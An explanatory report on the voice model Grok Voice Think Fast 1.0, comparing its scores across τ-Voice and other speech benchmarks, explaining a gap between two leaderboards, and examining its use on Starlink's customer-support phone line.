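τ-Voice tests only English, and every accent in it is synthetic. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, found that synthetic speech is good enough for rough comparisons between recognisers but can't separate close competitors or give their true accuracy. If the same holds here, the test can show that xAI's model had more trouble with accents than Google's, but not how many real callers from Dhaka it would fail.

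A voice agent may not detect some synthetic voices at all. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark built on τ-Voice's software. At the default setting of the voice activity detector, one of its voices failed to trigger the agent in any of 27 sessions. A more sensitive setting largely fixed the problem. The paper doesn't show that this happened in Sierra's tests, but it is worth ruling out before concluding that a model handles an accent poorly.

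The simulated caller reads a transcript of what the agent says instead of listening to it, so a garbled or mispronounced address wouldn't confuse it. Reviewers of the 91 failed calls could understand the agent every time, so using transcripts probably made little difference to the March scores. τ-Voice doesn't grade how natural the agent sounds or how satisfied a customer would be.

Ray and colleagues admit that their simulated caller is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the effect of such differences in text conversations. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the original airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models do the same with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose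 models, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less.

τ-Voice's caller has orders to be terse and to hold information back, which should help. But when Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more like their human participants, it became less like them overall. Real callers would probably bring τ-Voice scores down, though nobody has run the voice tasks with people to find out.

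Zhou and colleagues also question the database check. Their participants considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and a third of the officially passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The study used an older version of the tasks, with errors that Sierra has since corrected, so the disagreement may be smaller now. People can also misjudge whether a call succeeded. Mei Patel hung up satisfied even though three of her four changes had not been made.

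Sierra keeps the official caller voices private so that developers can't tune a model to them, but the tasks and their solutions have been online in some form since 2024. Newer models, including Think Fast 1.0, may therefore have been trained on them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another comparison of simulated and human customers, used an older model as its agent for this reason.

Finally, the score depends on which language model plays the caller. In their own benchmark, Bhosale and colleagues changed only this model, keeping the agent and tasks the same. The agent's pass rate ranged from 27% to 58%, a wider gap than between the best and worst voice agents in Sierra's March results. Each rate comes from just 45 calls, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A τ-Voice score therefore means little unless the caller's model and settings are known.

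## Why did the model score 67.3% on one leaderboard and 52.1% on another?

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 has two published scores on version 1.0 of τ-Voice, each giving the share of calls it handled successfully. It scored 67.3% on Sierra's own leaderboard, the figure xAI cited at launch. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself and got 52.1%.

### The launch scores by company

In its announcement, xAI compared the model with three others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 43.8%, xAI's own Grok Voice Fast 1.0 scored 38.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35.3%.

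The Daily Pac's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026), a repost of an article from the news site MarkTechPost, also gives scores for each of the benchmark's three invented companies, but it attaches several of them to the wrong models. It lists Grok Voice Fast 1.0 at 45.6% for the shop, 64% for the airline and 40.4% for the telecom provider. Those average 50.0%, not 38.3%. The writer probably took each company's scores from highest to lowest while keeping the models in a fixed order. Only one arrangement of the same numbers produces all the totals:

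| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 62.3% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 45.6% | 64.0% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 38.6% | 36.0% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 44.7% | 40.0% | 21.1% | 35.3% |

The bottom two rows match the results that Ray and colleagues published in March for xAI's December 2025 model and GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Realistic calls. xAI seems to have taken those scores from Sierra instead of retesting the older models.

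Most of Think Fast 1.0's lead over Gemini comes from telecom. Think Fast passed 84 of the 114 telecom tasks and Gemini passed 25, which accounts for about 17 of the 23.5 points between their totals. They passed 33 and 32 of the 50 airline tasks, respectively.

Neither xAI, in its announcement, nor Sierra, in its blog post about the benchmark (dated 1 May by Barres, a co-author of the benchmark), said who ran the test on Think Fast 1.0. Sierra probably ran or at least supervised it, since it keeps the official caller voices private, and Ray and colleagues wrote in the post that they had worked with every major provider of speech-to-speech models. They also promised recordings of the test calls with every voice entry on the leaderboard, so outsiders should be able to check how the model passed or failed.

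### How three scores become one

The total gives each company equal weight, even though the airline has fewer than half as many tasks as either of the others. The March scores of xAI's older model, 39% for retail, 36% for the airline and 40% for telecom, show the calculation:

(39 + 36 + 40) / 3 = 38.3

If every task counted equally, the result would be slightly higher:

(114 × 39 + 50 × 36 + 114 × 40) / 278 = 38.9

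For Think Fast 1.0, counting every task equally would give 67.6% instead of 67.3%. Artificial Analysis doesn't specify how it weighted the companies in version 1.0, but weighting can't explain the 15-point gap, because the two methods would differ by that much only if a model's airline score were almost 100 points above or below the average of its other two scores.

### A smaller lead at Artificial Analysis

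In its June announcement, Artificial Analysis ranked Think Fast 1.0 first, with 52.1% of tasks passed. No other model reached 40%, including OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2, which scored 39.8% at its high reasoning setting.

GPT-Realtime-2 had the best airline score in this test, 63%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Think Fast 1.0 therefore scored below 63% on the airline tasks, compared with 66% on Sierra's leaderboard. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8% overall, so if the airline, retail and telecom tasks are weighted equally, it averaged only about 28% on retail and telecom.

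xAI later used the lower total itself. When it launched Think Fast 2.0 in July, it published a comparison table with 52.1% for version 1.0 and 56.5% for version 2.0, which eesel's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*, a software vendor's blog post, reproduces. Both scores came from Artificial Analysis, so the table is a fairer comparison of the two models than setting 56.5% beside April's 67.3%.

### How much could be luck?

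A score based on 278 tasks would change somewhat if the benchmark had used a different set of similar tasks. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score of 67.3%, it is

√(0.673 × 0.327 / 278) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Equal weighting raises it to about 3.0, because the small airline set counts for more. The standard error of the 52.1% score is about 3.2 points if it comes from one run.

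The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The gap here is 15.2 points, about three and a half times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than once in a thousand comparisons. This calculation overstates the role of chance, because both tests used the same number of tasks from the same three companies. If those tasks were unusually hard for Grok, they would have lowered both scores.

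Sierra's repeat runs also suggest that chance explains only a few points of the gap. Ray and colleagues ran the Realistic retail calls twice, and their combined figures imply that xAI's and OpenAI's models each scored about 3.5 points lower the second time.

Artificial Analysis reduces this kind of noise by averaging the three newest trials where it has them, according to its methodology page. The 63% airline score must be such an average, since 63% of 50 tasks is 31.5 tasks. Think Fast 1.0's scores on Sierra's leaderboard all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, as they would after a single run. There is no evidence that xAI published the best of several runs, and even the best of ten would typically beat the average by only about five points.

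### The gap is unusually large for Grok

If Artificial Analysis had simply made the benchmark harder, other models should also have lost many points. They didn't:

| Model | Sierra | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% | −6.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% | +3.5 |
| GPT-Realtime (August 2025) | 30% | 30.4% | about 0 |

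The Gemini comparison is the least certain. Artificial Analysis got 37.7% with reasoning set to high and 26.2% with it set to minimal, and xAI didn't specify a setting for the 43.8% in its launch chart. The 30.4% comes from Artificial Analysis's December leaderboard, where the τ-Voice column is now labeled 2.0. Older models' scores in that column haven't changed since the summer, so the 30.4% is probably also from version 1.0.

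Whatever caused the gap therefore affected Grok much more than the other models. It might have hurt Grok in Artificial Analysis's test or helped it in Sierra's. The published descriptions of the two tests leave several possibilities:

| Part of the test | What the companies documented | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's voices | Different voices | Perhaps, but this is conjecture |
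| Repeated trials | Artificial Analysis averages up to three | Only a few points of it |
| Caller's language model | GPT-4.1 in both | Unlikely |
| Instructions to the agent | Sierra gives the full text, Artificial Analysis an outline | Perhaps, but this is conjecture |
| Silence timer and reasoning level | Neither gives its settings for this model | Perhaps, but this is conjecture |
| Length limit on calls | Sierra gives two different limits, Artificial Analysis none | Perhaps, but this is conjecture |
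| Version of the tasks | Same number of tasks, but Artificial Analysis gives no version | Unlikely |
| Changes to the model | Neither mentions any | Perhaps, but this is conjecture |

The caller's voices are the most plausible explanation for the gap. Artificial Analysis created its own voices from written descriptions adapted from Sierra's public ones. The two sets of descriptions are nearly identical (both include a man from Dhaka who sounds far away), but a speech synthesiser can produce quite different voices from the same description.

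xAI's December 2025 model lost 18 points on retail calls when Sierra added accents, while Google's lost one. If Think Fast 1.0 inherited that weakness, a harder set of voices could have hurt it more than its rivals. On the other hand, Ray and colleagues expect improvements that developers make with substitute voices to carry over to the official ones. Running Think Fast 1.0 with both sets of voices and no other changes would settle the question, but neither company has published such a test.

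Sierra tells the agent to have callers spell out names and email addresses, and to ask again if it can't find the account. Artificial Analysis says only that it prompts the model as a customer support agent and gives it tools and a policy document. If its prompt leaves out the spelling advice, agents would probably fail to identify callers more often. That would affect every model, though perhaps not equally.

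The silence timer could affect Grok's score more than other models' scores, because xAI's older model often interrupted callers. Reasoning could also affect the score, since neither evaluator's description of its τ-Voice test confirms that Think Fast 1.0 had it switched on.

The limit on call length is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. Ray and colleagues give the limit as 20 minutes in their list of settings and as 10 minutes in their analysis of failed calls. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a summary of Artificial Analysis's results, puts Grok's average call at 5.6 minutes, near the top of a range from 2.4 to 6.4. A strict limit would therefore cut off more of Grok's calls than those of a model with shorter calls, but Grok's average is well under both limits.

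Changes to the tasks or the model seem unlikely to explain the gap. Artificial Analysis based its test on τ-Voice, so it probably used the tasks with Sierra's March corrections. xAI could have updated Think Fast 1.0 between the two tests without changing its name, but the update would have had to make the model much worse at customer service, and it would be strange for xAI to keep such an update.

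Training on the published tasks and their solutions probably doesn't explain the gap, although it could have inflated the model's scores. Both evaluators used Sierra's tasks, so a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher in both tests.

### First place in both tests

Think Fast 1.0 came first in both rankings, but its lead was much smaller at Artificial Analysis. It beat GPT-Realtime-1.5 by 32 points on Sierra's leaderboard and 13 at Artificial Analysis, and it beat Gemini 3.1 Flash Live by 23.5 and 14.4 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain even the smaller leads.

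The ranking of the models behind Grok was less stable. Gemini was well ahead of GPT-Realtime-1.5 in xAI's launch comparison but about a point behind it on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. A company choosing between models should therefore compare scores from the same evaluator and give little weight to differences of a few points.

The safer estimate of the share of tasks the model can complete is 52.1%, because Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, averages repeated trials where it has them, and had no part in designing the benchmark or launching the model. Sierra's 67.3% isn't necessarily wrong. If the voices caused the gap, each score could be accurate for the callers in its test.

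### Did reasoning cause the jump?

Ray and colleagues attribute the model's success on Sierra's leaderboard to reasoning. They describe a jump of 29 points in roughly two months and write that explicit reasoning brings "a step change in tool-use reliability", as it had for text models. Think Fast 1.0 did score 29 points higher than Grok Voice Fast 1.0, but the older model's scores are the ones Sierra published for xAI's December 2025 model, which came out four months before Think Fast 1.0, not two.

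xAI may have changed much more than the reasoning in those four months. Better recognition of names and email addresses, for example, would also raise the score. To isolate the effect of reasoning, someone would have to run the benchmark on Think Fast 1.0 with reasoning on and off. xAI offers both settings, but no published test compares them.

Artificial Analysis has made a similar comparison for models from Google and OpenAI:

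| Model | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26.2% | 37.7% | 11.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.8% | 39.8% | 9.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 22.5% | 29.4% | 6.9 |

Extra reasoning helped all four models, which supports part of Sierra's explanation. But the largest gain was 11.5 points, and Grok would have to gain two and a half times as much from reasoning to explain the whole jump. That is possible, since "minimal" may still include some reasoning and xAI may use reasoning more effectively. More likely, reasoning explains a substantial part of the improvement and other changes to the model explain the rest.

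Sierra also sells voice agents to businesses, so it benefits if customers believe that voice agents are rapidly becoming reliable. This gives it no obvious reason to favour xAI over OpenAI or Google.

How Think Fast 1.0 compares with text models depends on which score is used. Ray and colleagues wrote that voice agents had overtaken GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning text model that scored 54%, and had reached about 79% of the best text models' performance. With Artificial Analysis's score of 52.1%, Think Fast 1.0 would still be just behind GPT-4.1 and at about 61% of the best text models' performance. This comparison is only approximate because the text scores come from Sierra's own tests.

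## How did it do on other tests of speech models?

xAI's launch claim was about a single benchmark, τ-Voice. Evaluators have published results for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 on at least five other tests. It had the highest score on two of them and came a close second on a third. It did much worse on the other two, which measure how well a model handles pauses and interruptions and which models people prefer talking to.

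### Spoken puzzles

Big Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken questions, split equally among logical arguments, walking directions, counting, and chains of people who lie or tell the truth. In one of the direction questions, someone takes ten steps, turns around, takes four steps and then six more, and turns around again. The model has to say whether that person is back at the start (they are). A language model compares the spoken answer with the official one.

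When the test came out, Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 92% of the questions right in text, but only 66% when it had to listen and speak. By May 2026, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, Think Fast 1.0 was second with 97.1%, behind the Chinese company StepFun's Step-Audio R1.1 with 97.6%. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, both set to high reasoning, tied for third with 96.6%.

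First and third place differ by only ten questions in a thousand. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the order could easily be due to chance.

A month later, Artificial Analysis described Think Fast 1.0 as the leader on Big Bench Audio, with the same 97.1%. The June list included only models with results on all three tests in a new index. Step-Audio R1.1, which ranked higher on the full leaderboard, was apparently left out because it had a result on only one of them.

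### When to speak and when to wait

Full Duplex Bench tests a speech model's timing. Artificial Analysis uses a part of it that covers four situations: the model should wait when the speaker pauses, reply when the speaker has finished, answer a question that interrupts it, and keep talking through a backchannel such as "uh-huh".

GPT-Realtime-2 led this test with 96.1% at minimal reasoning and scored 95.3% at high. The June announcement doesn't give a score for Think Fast 1.0, but it does give the model's index score, which is the plain average of three results. The missing one follows from the other two:

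3 × 75.7 − 97.1 − 52.1 = 77.9

Rounding could change this figure by about 0.3 points. Averaging the individual results of GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini in the same way gives their June index scores, so the method appears sound.

Think Fast 1.0 handled about 78% of the situations correctly, about 17 percentage points below GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning. This is its clearest weakness in the automated tests. Gemini scored lower, at 74.3%.

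The total doesn't show which situations the model handled badly. If the four count equally, a model could score 78% by being mediocre at all of them, or by handling three perfectly and getting nearly every example of the fourth wrong. On τ-Voice, xAI's December 2025 model ignored most backchannels but often cut callers off. If Think Fast 1.0 behaves the same way, it probably lost most of its points on pauses.

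### Second place in the June index

The index combined these two tests and τ-Voice with equal weight. GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning came first with 77.2%, and Think Fast 1.0 came second with 75.7%.

Think Fast 1.0 scored higher on two of the three tests. Its 12-point lead on τ-Voice added about four points to its index score, but its deficit on Full Duplex Bench subtracted nearly six. Big Bench Audio made almost no difference.

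The models' ranking depends on how the index weights its three tests. A company that cares mainly about completed tasks might give τ-Voice half the weight and the other two a quarter each, which would put Think Fast 1.0 ahead by 69.8% to 67.9%. Neither weighting is more correct, so the index is a poor basis for calling either model the best.

### Five phone lines and a lost pedestrian

DuplexWorld, released in August 2026, is a broader test of whether agents can finish a job. Bhosale and colleagues at the data company Centific and the University of Maryland scored five commercial systems on 144 scenarios in six settings. They ran each scenario five times, and the calls averaged about 15 minutes.

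Five of the settings are phone lines, for banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics. The caller has already tried self-service without success, and the agent can't pass the call to anyone else. Some callers have one simple request. Others have several, tell a long story, change their minds halfway through, or ask for something that the agent must refuse. On the travel line, the right outcome is most often to change nothing, so an agent that tries too hard to help will fail.

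As in τ-Voice, the records must end up in the right state, and the agent gets no partial credit. Many scenarios also require the agent to take particular actions or say particular things.

In the sixth setting, Pathfinding, the agent guides a pedestrian through a simplified street grid to a particular entrance. It has a map and the walker's approximate position, but no tool that tells it which way the walker is facing, and the walker won't respond to compass directions. The agent therefore has to work out the walker's direction from the conversation before an instruction like "turn left" is useful. The walker also keeps moving, so an instruction can be out of date when it arrives.

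In one scenario, the walker stands at Madison Avenue and East 43rd Street and wants a pharmacy on Third Avenue. Gemini got the walker there in five blocks, the minimum, in less than two and a half minutes. GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini led the walker through fifteen blocks without reaching the pharmacy.

To pass, the walker must still be at the destination when the call ends, and the route can be at most a third longer than the shortest one. In a scenario with closed pavements that weren't on the map, Think Fast 1.0 found the only way through, but the run failed because the walker covered 19 blocks when seven would have been enough.

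### A tie on the phone, a lead on the street

The table shows the share of calls each system passed. The last column shows the word error rate for spoken credentials, the details callers give to identify themselves.

| System | Five phone lines | Pathfinding | All six | Credential errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 48.1% | 53.3% | 49.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 48.0% | 20.0% | 43.3% | 10.4% |
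| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 37.9% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 20.7% | 8.9% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 33.3% |

Think Fast 1.0 has the highest overall score, but its lead over GPT-Realtime-2.1 comes entirely from Pathfinding. For a company choosing a customer-service agent, the two are effectively tied, because their scores on the phone lines are a tenth of a point apart and each has a margin of error of almost four points.

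The overall lead of 5.7 points is harder to judge. Bhosale and colleagues say they treat a difference as unresolved when the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval for GPT-Realtime-2.1 runs from 39.8% to 46.8%. The one for Think Fast 1.0 should run from about 45% to 53%, judging by the margin on its phone calls and the number of its navigation calls. These intervals overlap, so the lead is unresolved by their rule, though they describe the order as clean.

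Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is probably real. The 5.7-point lead is just larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.3 points. But that margin treats the five runs of each scenario as unrelated calls, and Pathfinding has only nine scenarios. The lead could be considerably smaller or larger with nine different scenarios.

In Pathfinding, Think Fast 1.0's lead over GPT-Realtime-2.1 is too large to be due to a few unlucky calls, and it holds whether the limit on detours is loose or strict. Its lead over Gemini depends on the limit. Gemini got 98% of its walkers to the destination, against 87% for Think Fast 1.0, and would lead by 80% to 76% if the limit were twice the shortest route.

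There is also some doubt about which version of Grok was tested. Bhosale and colleagues identify it as Think Fast 1.0, but the name in their logs is just "xai-realtime", with no version number. They made the navigation calls from 1 to 3 August, a few days after xAI released Think Fast 2.0. The paper doesn't rule out that xAI's service had already switched to the newer model by default, in which case the Pathfinding result would belong to version 2.0.

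### Where Grok gained and lost points

GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best turn-taking score over the six settings, although Think Fast 1.0 beat it in Pathfinding. GPT-Realtime-2.1 also misheard fewer credentials. The confidence intervals overlap slightly here too, but the difference is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about three, so GPT-Realtime-2.1 probably did hear better.

Think Fast 1.0 made up for this by more often leaving the phone lines' records in the right state. Working back from the published averages, it did so in about 76% of calls, compared with 66% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. It lost that advantage because GPT-Realtime-2.1 more often took the required actions and told the caller what the scenario demanded. τ-Voice relies mostly on the final state of the database, where Think Fast 1.0 was stronger, so a benchmark with more rules about procedure would probably have shown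 a smaller lead.

When callers revised something after the agent had begun to act on it, Think Fast 1.0 passed 67% of calls and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 44%. This fits xAI's demonstration, in which a speaker corrects an address partway through. When the agent had to refuse a request, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 57% and Think Fast 1.0 passed 45%. Each figure comes from 75 calls, so only the first difference is large enough to take seriously.

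In both pathfinding and τ-Voice's telecom tasks, where Think Fast 1.0 gained most of its lead over Gemini, the person on the other end has to carry out some of the steps. Think Fast 1.0 may be good at guiding people, which would explain both results, but the evidence is thin. On DuplexWorld's phone lines, which include calls where the agent talks the caller through a procedure, it led GPT-Realtime-2.1 by only 47% to 41%.

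### Three successes out of three

Bhosale and colleagues also calculated how often a system would succeed in three attempts out of three. If a system passes a scenario in four of its five runs, its ordinary score for that scenario is 80%. Only four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only passes, so its three-out-of-three score is 40%.

On this measure, Think Fast 1.0 keeps 54% of its ordinary score, falling from 49% to about 26%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 falls from 43% to 21%, and Gemini from 40% to 17%. When all five runs have to succeed, the best system scores only 15%.

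Some drop is unavoidable. If every scenario were equally hard and each run were like a separate coin toss, a 49% score would become

0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.12

or 12%. The actual figure is more than twice as high because the failures cluster. Think Fast 1.0 handles some requests nearly every time and others almost never. That is better news for a company than random failure would be, since it can test its own common requests several times each and send the unreliable ones to people. One successful trial of each would not reveal the problem.

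These levels, like τ-Voice scores, hold only for the simulated caller used in the test.

### Names, addresses and medications

Many τ-Voice calls failed because the agent misheard a name or an email address. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests only whether an agent can take down such details. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent calls someone back to get a missing detail, such as the name of a medication left out of a clinic's record. The person cooperates fully and spells accurately when asked. To pass, the agent must enter the exact value under ordinary conditions, again with heavy noise, and again with frequent interruptions.

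Think Fast 1.0 passed 41% of the tasks. GPT-Realtime-2, which Ray and Barres tested at two reasoning levels, and Gemini passed between 14% and 20%. This lead is much too large to be due to chance, unlike the one in DuplexWorld. Ray and Barres also give the exact version of the model they tested, but they used τ-Voice's software, so the result is not fully independent of the benchmark on which Grok had already done best.

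Think Fast 1.0 did best, but it still got 42% of values wrong on its first attempt, compared with 65% for Gemini and 69% for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning level. It then checked nearly every value, right or wrong, by reading it back or asking for the spelling, but only 24% of the errors it checked ended up correct. Out of 100 values, it would get 42 wrong, check about 40 of those and fix about ten.

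This weakens the protection a read-back offers. The Birch Road caller could hear the wrong house number and correct it, but the agent might still save a wrong one. Ray and Barres found that agents often kept the error or made up a new value. Addresses were among the harder details. Across all systems, 10% of address tasks passed under all three conditions, compared with 60% for dates and 2% for medications.

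Developers can reduce the problem with better instructions. When the prompt laid out each step (ask, spell or read back, correct, confirm), Think Fast 1.0's score rose to 54% and the other systems gained more. Calls became 21 to 28 seconds longer, which seems worthwhile for getting a delivery address right.

In DuplexWorld, an OpenAI model recognized credentials more accurately than Think Fast 1.0, which seems to conflict with Ray and Barres's result. But DuplexWorld tested GPT-Realtime-2.1, a newer model than the one Ray and Barres tried, and counted wrong words instead of wrong values. A single misheard letter makes a whole email address wrong. Think Fast 1.0 may well have been better than GPT-Realtime-2 at capturing details and worse than GPT-Realtime-2.1.

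Ray and Barres also compared results across callers' voices. The gap between the voices each model handled best and worst was 15 points for Think Fast 1.0, 27 for GPT-Realtime-2 and 28 for Gemini. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference between voices for Grok. The accent problem in xAI's December model may therefore have eased, though a test with so few calls per voice could miss a moderate problem.

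### What people preferred

All of these tests use synthetic speech, but in the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants talk to the models. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives the example of a new dental patient who wants a check-up on Tuesday at 9:30, or on the earliest free morning if that time is taken. The participant makes the call to two unnamed models and then chooses the conversation they preferred. The Arena has 35 such scenarios, and in 15 of them the model has to complete a task with tools.

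Think Fast 1.0 did poorly on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*. A version from around the launch in August 2026 ranked it 15th of 21 systems, with a preference rating of 839. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 161 points means people would choose Think Fast 1.0 over GPT-Realtime-1.5 about 28% of the time. Its rating has a margin of error of 27 points, which is far too small to put it near the top.

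It wasn't especially good at completing these tasks either. It made the correct final tool calls in 80.7% of eligible conversations, which placed it tenth. GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning did so in 89.8%, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. On τ-Voice, Think Fast 1.0 had led the same model by 12 points. The Arena's tasks are simpler (the dental example has a few lines of house rules instead of a long policy document), so strength in complicated cases would count for less. Real people's voices and impatience may also have hurt it, but nobody has separated these effects.

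A high preference ranking doesn't mean that an agent reliably completes its tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal reasoning first for preference, although it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Like Mei Patel, some participants may have hung up satisfied even though the agent hadn't done what they asked.

It is less clear why people disliked talking to Think Fast 1.0. Artificial Analysis found that the preferred models tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce fewer strange noises. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini at high reasoning came second while taking more than twice as long as Grok to start speaking. Gemini also did slightly worse than Grok on Full Duplex Bench, which suggests that poor timing wasn't the main cause. Ray and Barres found clear speech defects, such as mispronounced or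 missing words, in 4.1% of Grok's utterances, the highest rate in their test. Gemini's rate was 3.6%, so such defects probably don't explain much of the gap either. The remaining possible explanations are the character of the voice and what the model said, which none of the automated scores measure well.

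## What does it do on Starlink's phone line, and how well?

For years, Starlink customers couldn't report a fault by phone. They sent a written request, called a ticket, through the app or website. Rivera (2026), in *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service*, puts the usual wait at a few days, though some customers reported waiting up to three weeks. Anyone whose dish had failed also needed another internet connection to send the ticket.

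Some US customers complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. Telecompetitor's *FCC documents reveal top Starlink complaints*, which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,000 complaints over five years. About 36% contain the word "support" and 28% the word "ticket". Word counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that many of these customers had trouble getting help.

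In 2024, SpaceX opened a hotline in the US and Canada for connection problems. At first it ran only on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Central Time. By February 2026 it ran around the clock and also covered Australia and New Zealand, according to Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026). Callers had to give the phone number registered to their account.

Starlink first used Grok in customer support as a text chatbot, in its app and then, by January 2026, on its website, according to ISPreview's *Starlink Add Grok-powered AI Chatbot to Support Broadband Users on Website* (2026). Starlink's annual review, *Progress 2025*, says the chatbot could already diagnose hardware faults, order replacements and issue service credits. It also had access to a customer's payments, orders, previous contacts and telemetry (technical readings from the equipment). The phone agent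 can do much the same things, so Starlink probably gave it many of the chatbot's tools.

### What a caller meets

The agent answers calls to 1-888-GO-STARLINK with "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok," according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (15 April 2026). Callers say what they want instead of using a keypad menu, and the agent troubleshoots the connection, answers questions about plans or takes the details for a new account. They no longer have to verify a registered phone number before they get help.

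At that time, callers who wanted a person could give their time zone and preferred hours, and the agent would schedule a callback. In one test, a human agent called back within minutes of a service complaint. According to DishyTech's *Starlink in 2026* (2026), a customer review published later that year, callers can ask for a transfer if the problem is too complex for the AI. The older hotline numbers also remained in use, and Rivera still listed them in May.

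Parts of the service existed before Tech Newsday described it as new. LiveKit wrote in December 2025 that Grok was working on Starlink's support lines. Tesla North's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Now Taking Your Starlink Orders* (2026) reported on 4 February that Americans could order Starlink from Grok on the same number in less than two minutes. Grok may have started with orders and some of the support calls, then become the first to answer every call by April.

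### What the agent can do alone

In its April launch announcement, xAI said a single agent on the line used 28 tools across hundreds of support and sales procedures. It could troubleshoot hardware, order replacements and grant service credits without a person's approval. Replacements and credits cost Starlink money, so the agent has more authority than one that only answers questions or passes messages to staff.

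xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026), a customer story from August, describes the steps for a hardware fault. The agent runs diagnostics, looks up the replacement options, confirms the address on file and ships the part. For a sale, it helps the caller choose between Residential, the home service, and Roam, the one for travellers. It then looks up the address and takes the order through checkout.

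Using the address on file avoids one of the model's weaknesses, which is taking down spoken details. An existing customer hears the stored address and only has to say yes or no. New customers and people who have moved still have to dictate an address, so the Birch Road problem still applies to them.

### What the April figures leave open

xAI gave two results in April. In 20% of sales inquiries, the caller bought Starlink service during the call. In 70% of support inquiries, the agent resolved the matter with "no human in the loop".

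It isn't clear whether Think Fast 1.0 produced these results. xAI published them on the day it released the model, so they must describe earlier calls. Starlink was a development partner and may have had the model before its release. But xAI credits the results to "Grok Voice", a name that also covers the older model.

xAI also didn't give the number of calls or the period they covered. If the 70% came from a trial of 200 calls, chance alone could have moved it by about six points either way. With tens of thousands of calls, chance would hardly matter, but the company would still have to choose which calls to count and when to call a problem resolved.

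For example, xAI didn't explain how it counts a call that ends with an appointment for a human callback. No person took part in that call, but the agent didn't solve the caller's problem. The phrase "no human in the loop" suggests that xAI excludes such calls, but a phone system that only logs transfers would include them. xAI also didn't explain how it counts callers who hang up in frustration.

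xAI gave no figure for repeat calls or customer satisfaction either. The August story quotes Jeff Honeywell, Starlink's director of customer experience, who says the agent has "transformed our customer interactions". That is praise from a manager at a company with the same owner as xAI, and it comes without a survey score.

The biggest omission is a comparison with human agents. Grok's 20% sales rate would be impressive if they sold to 15% of the same callers, but if they sold to 30%, Starlink would be losing customers by using Grok. Starlink could measure the difference by sending a random tenth of its sales calls to human staff.

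### Resolved or merely contained?

A call centre's resolution rate is the share of support inquiries that the company counts as settled without a human agent. Its containment rate is the share of calls that never reach a human agent, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Containment is easy to measure because the phone system records every transfer, but to measure resolution well, the company has to find out what happened after the call.

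The following numbers are invented. A company gets 1,000 support calls a day, each about a different fault. To save money, it tells its AI agent to suggest two more fixes before offering a transfer.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls that stay with the AI agent | 600 | 700 |
| Problems the AI agent solves | 480 | 490 |
| Calls that reach a person | 400 | 300 |
| Problems that people solve | 360 | 270 |
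| Containment rate | 60% | 70% |
| All problems solved | 840 | 760 |

Another 100 callers now stay with the AI agent. The extra suggestions help ten of them, and the other 90 give up. Containment rises by ten points, but the number of solved problems falls by 80.

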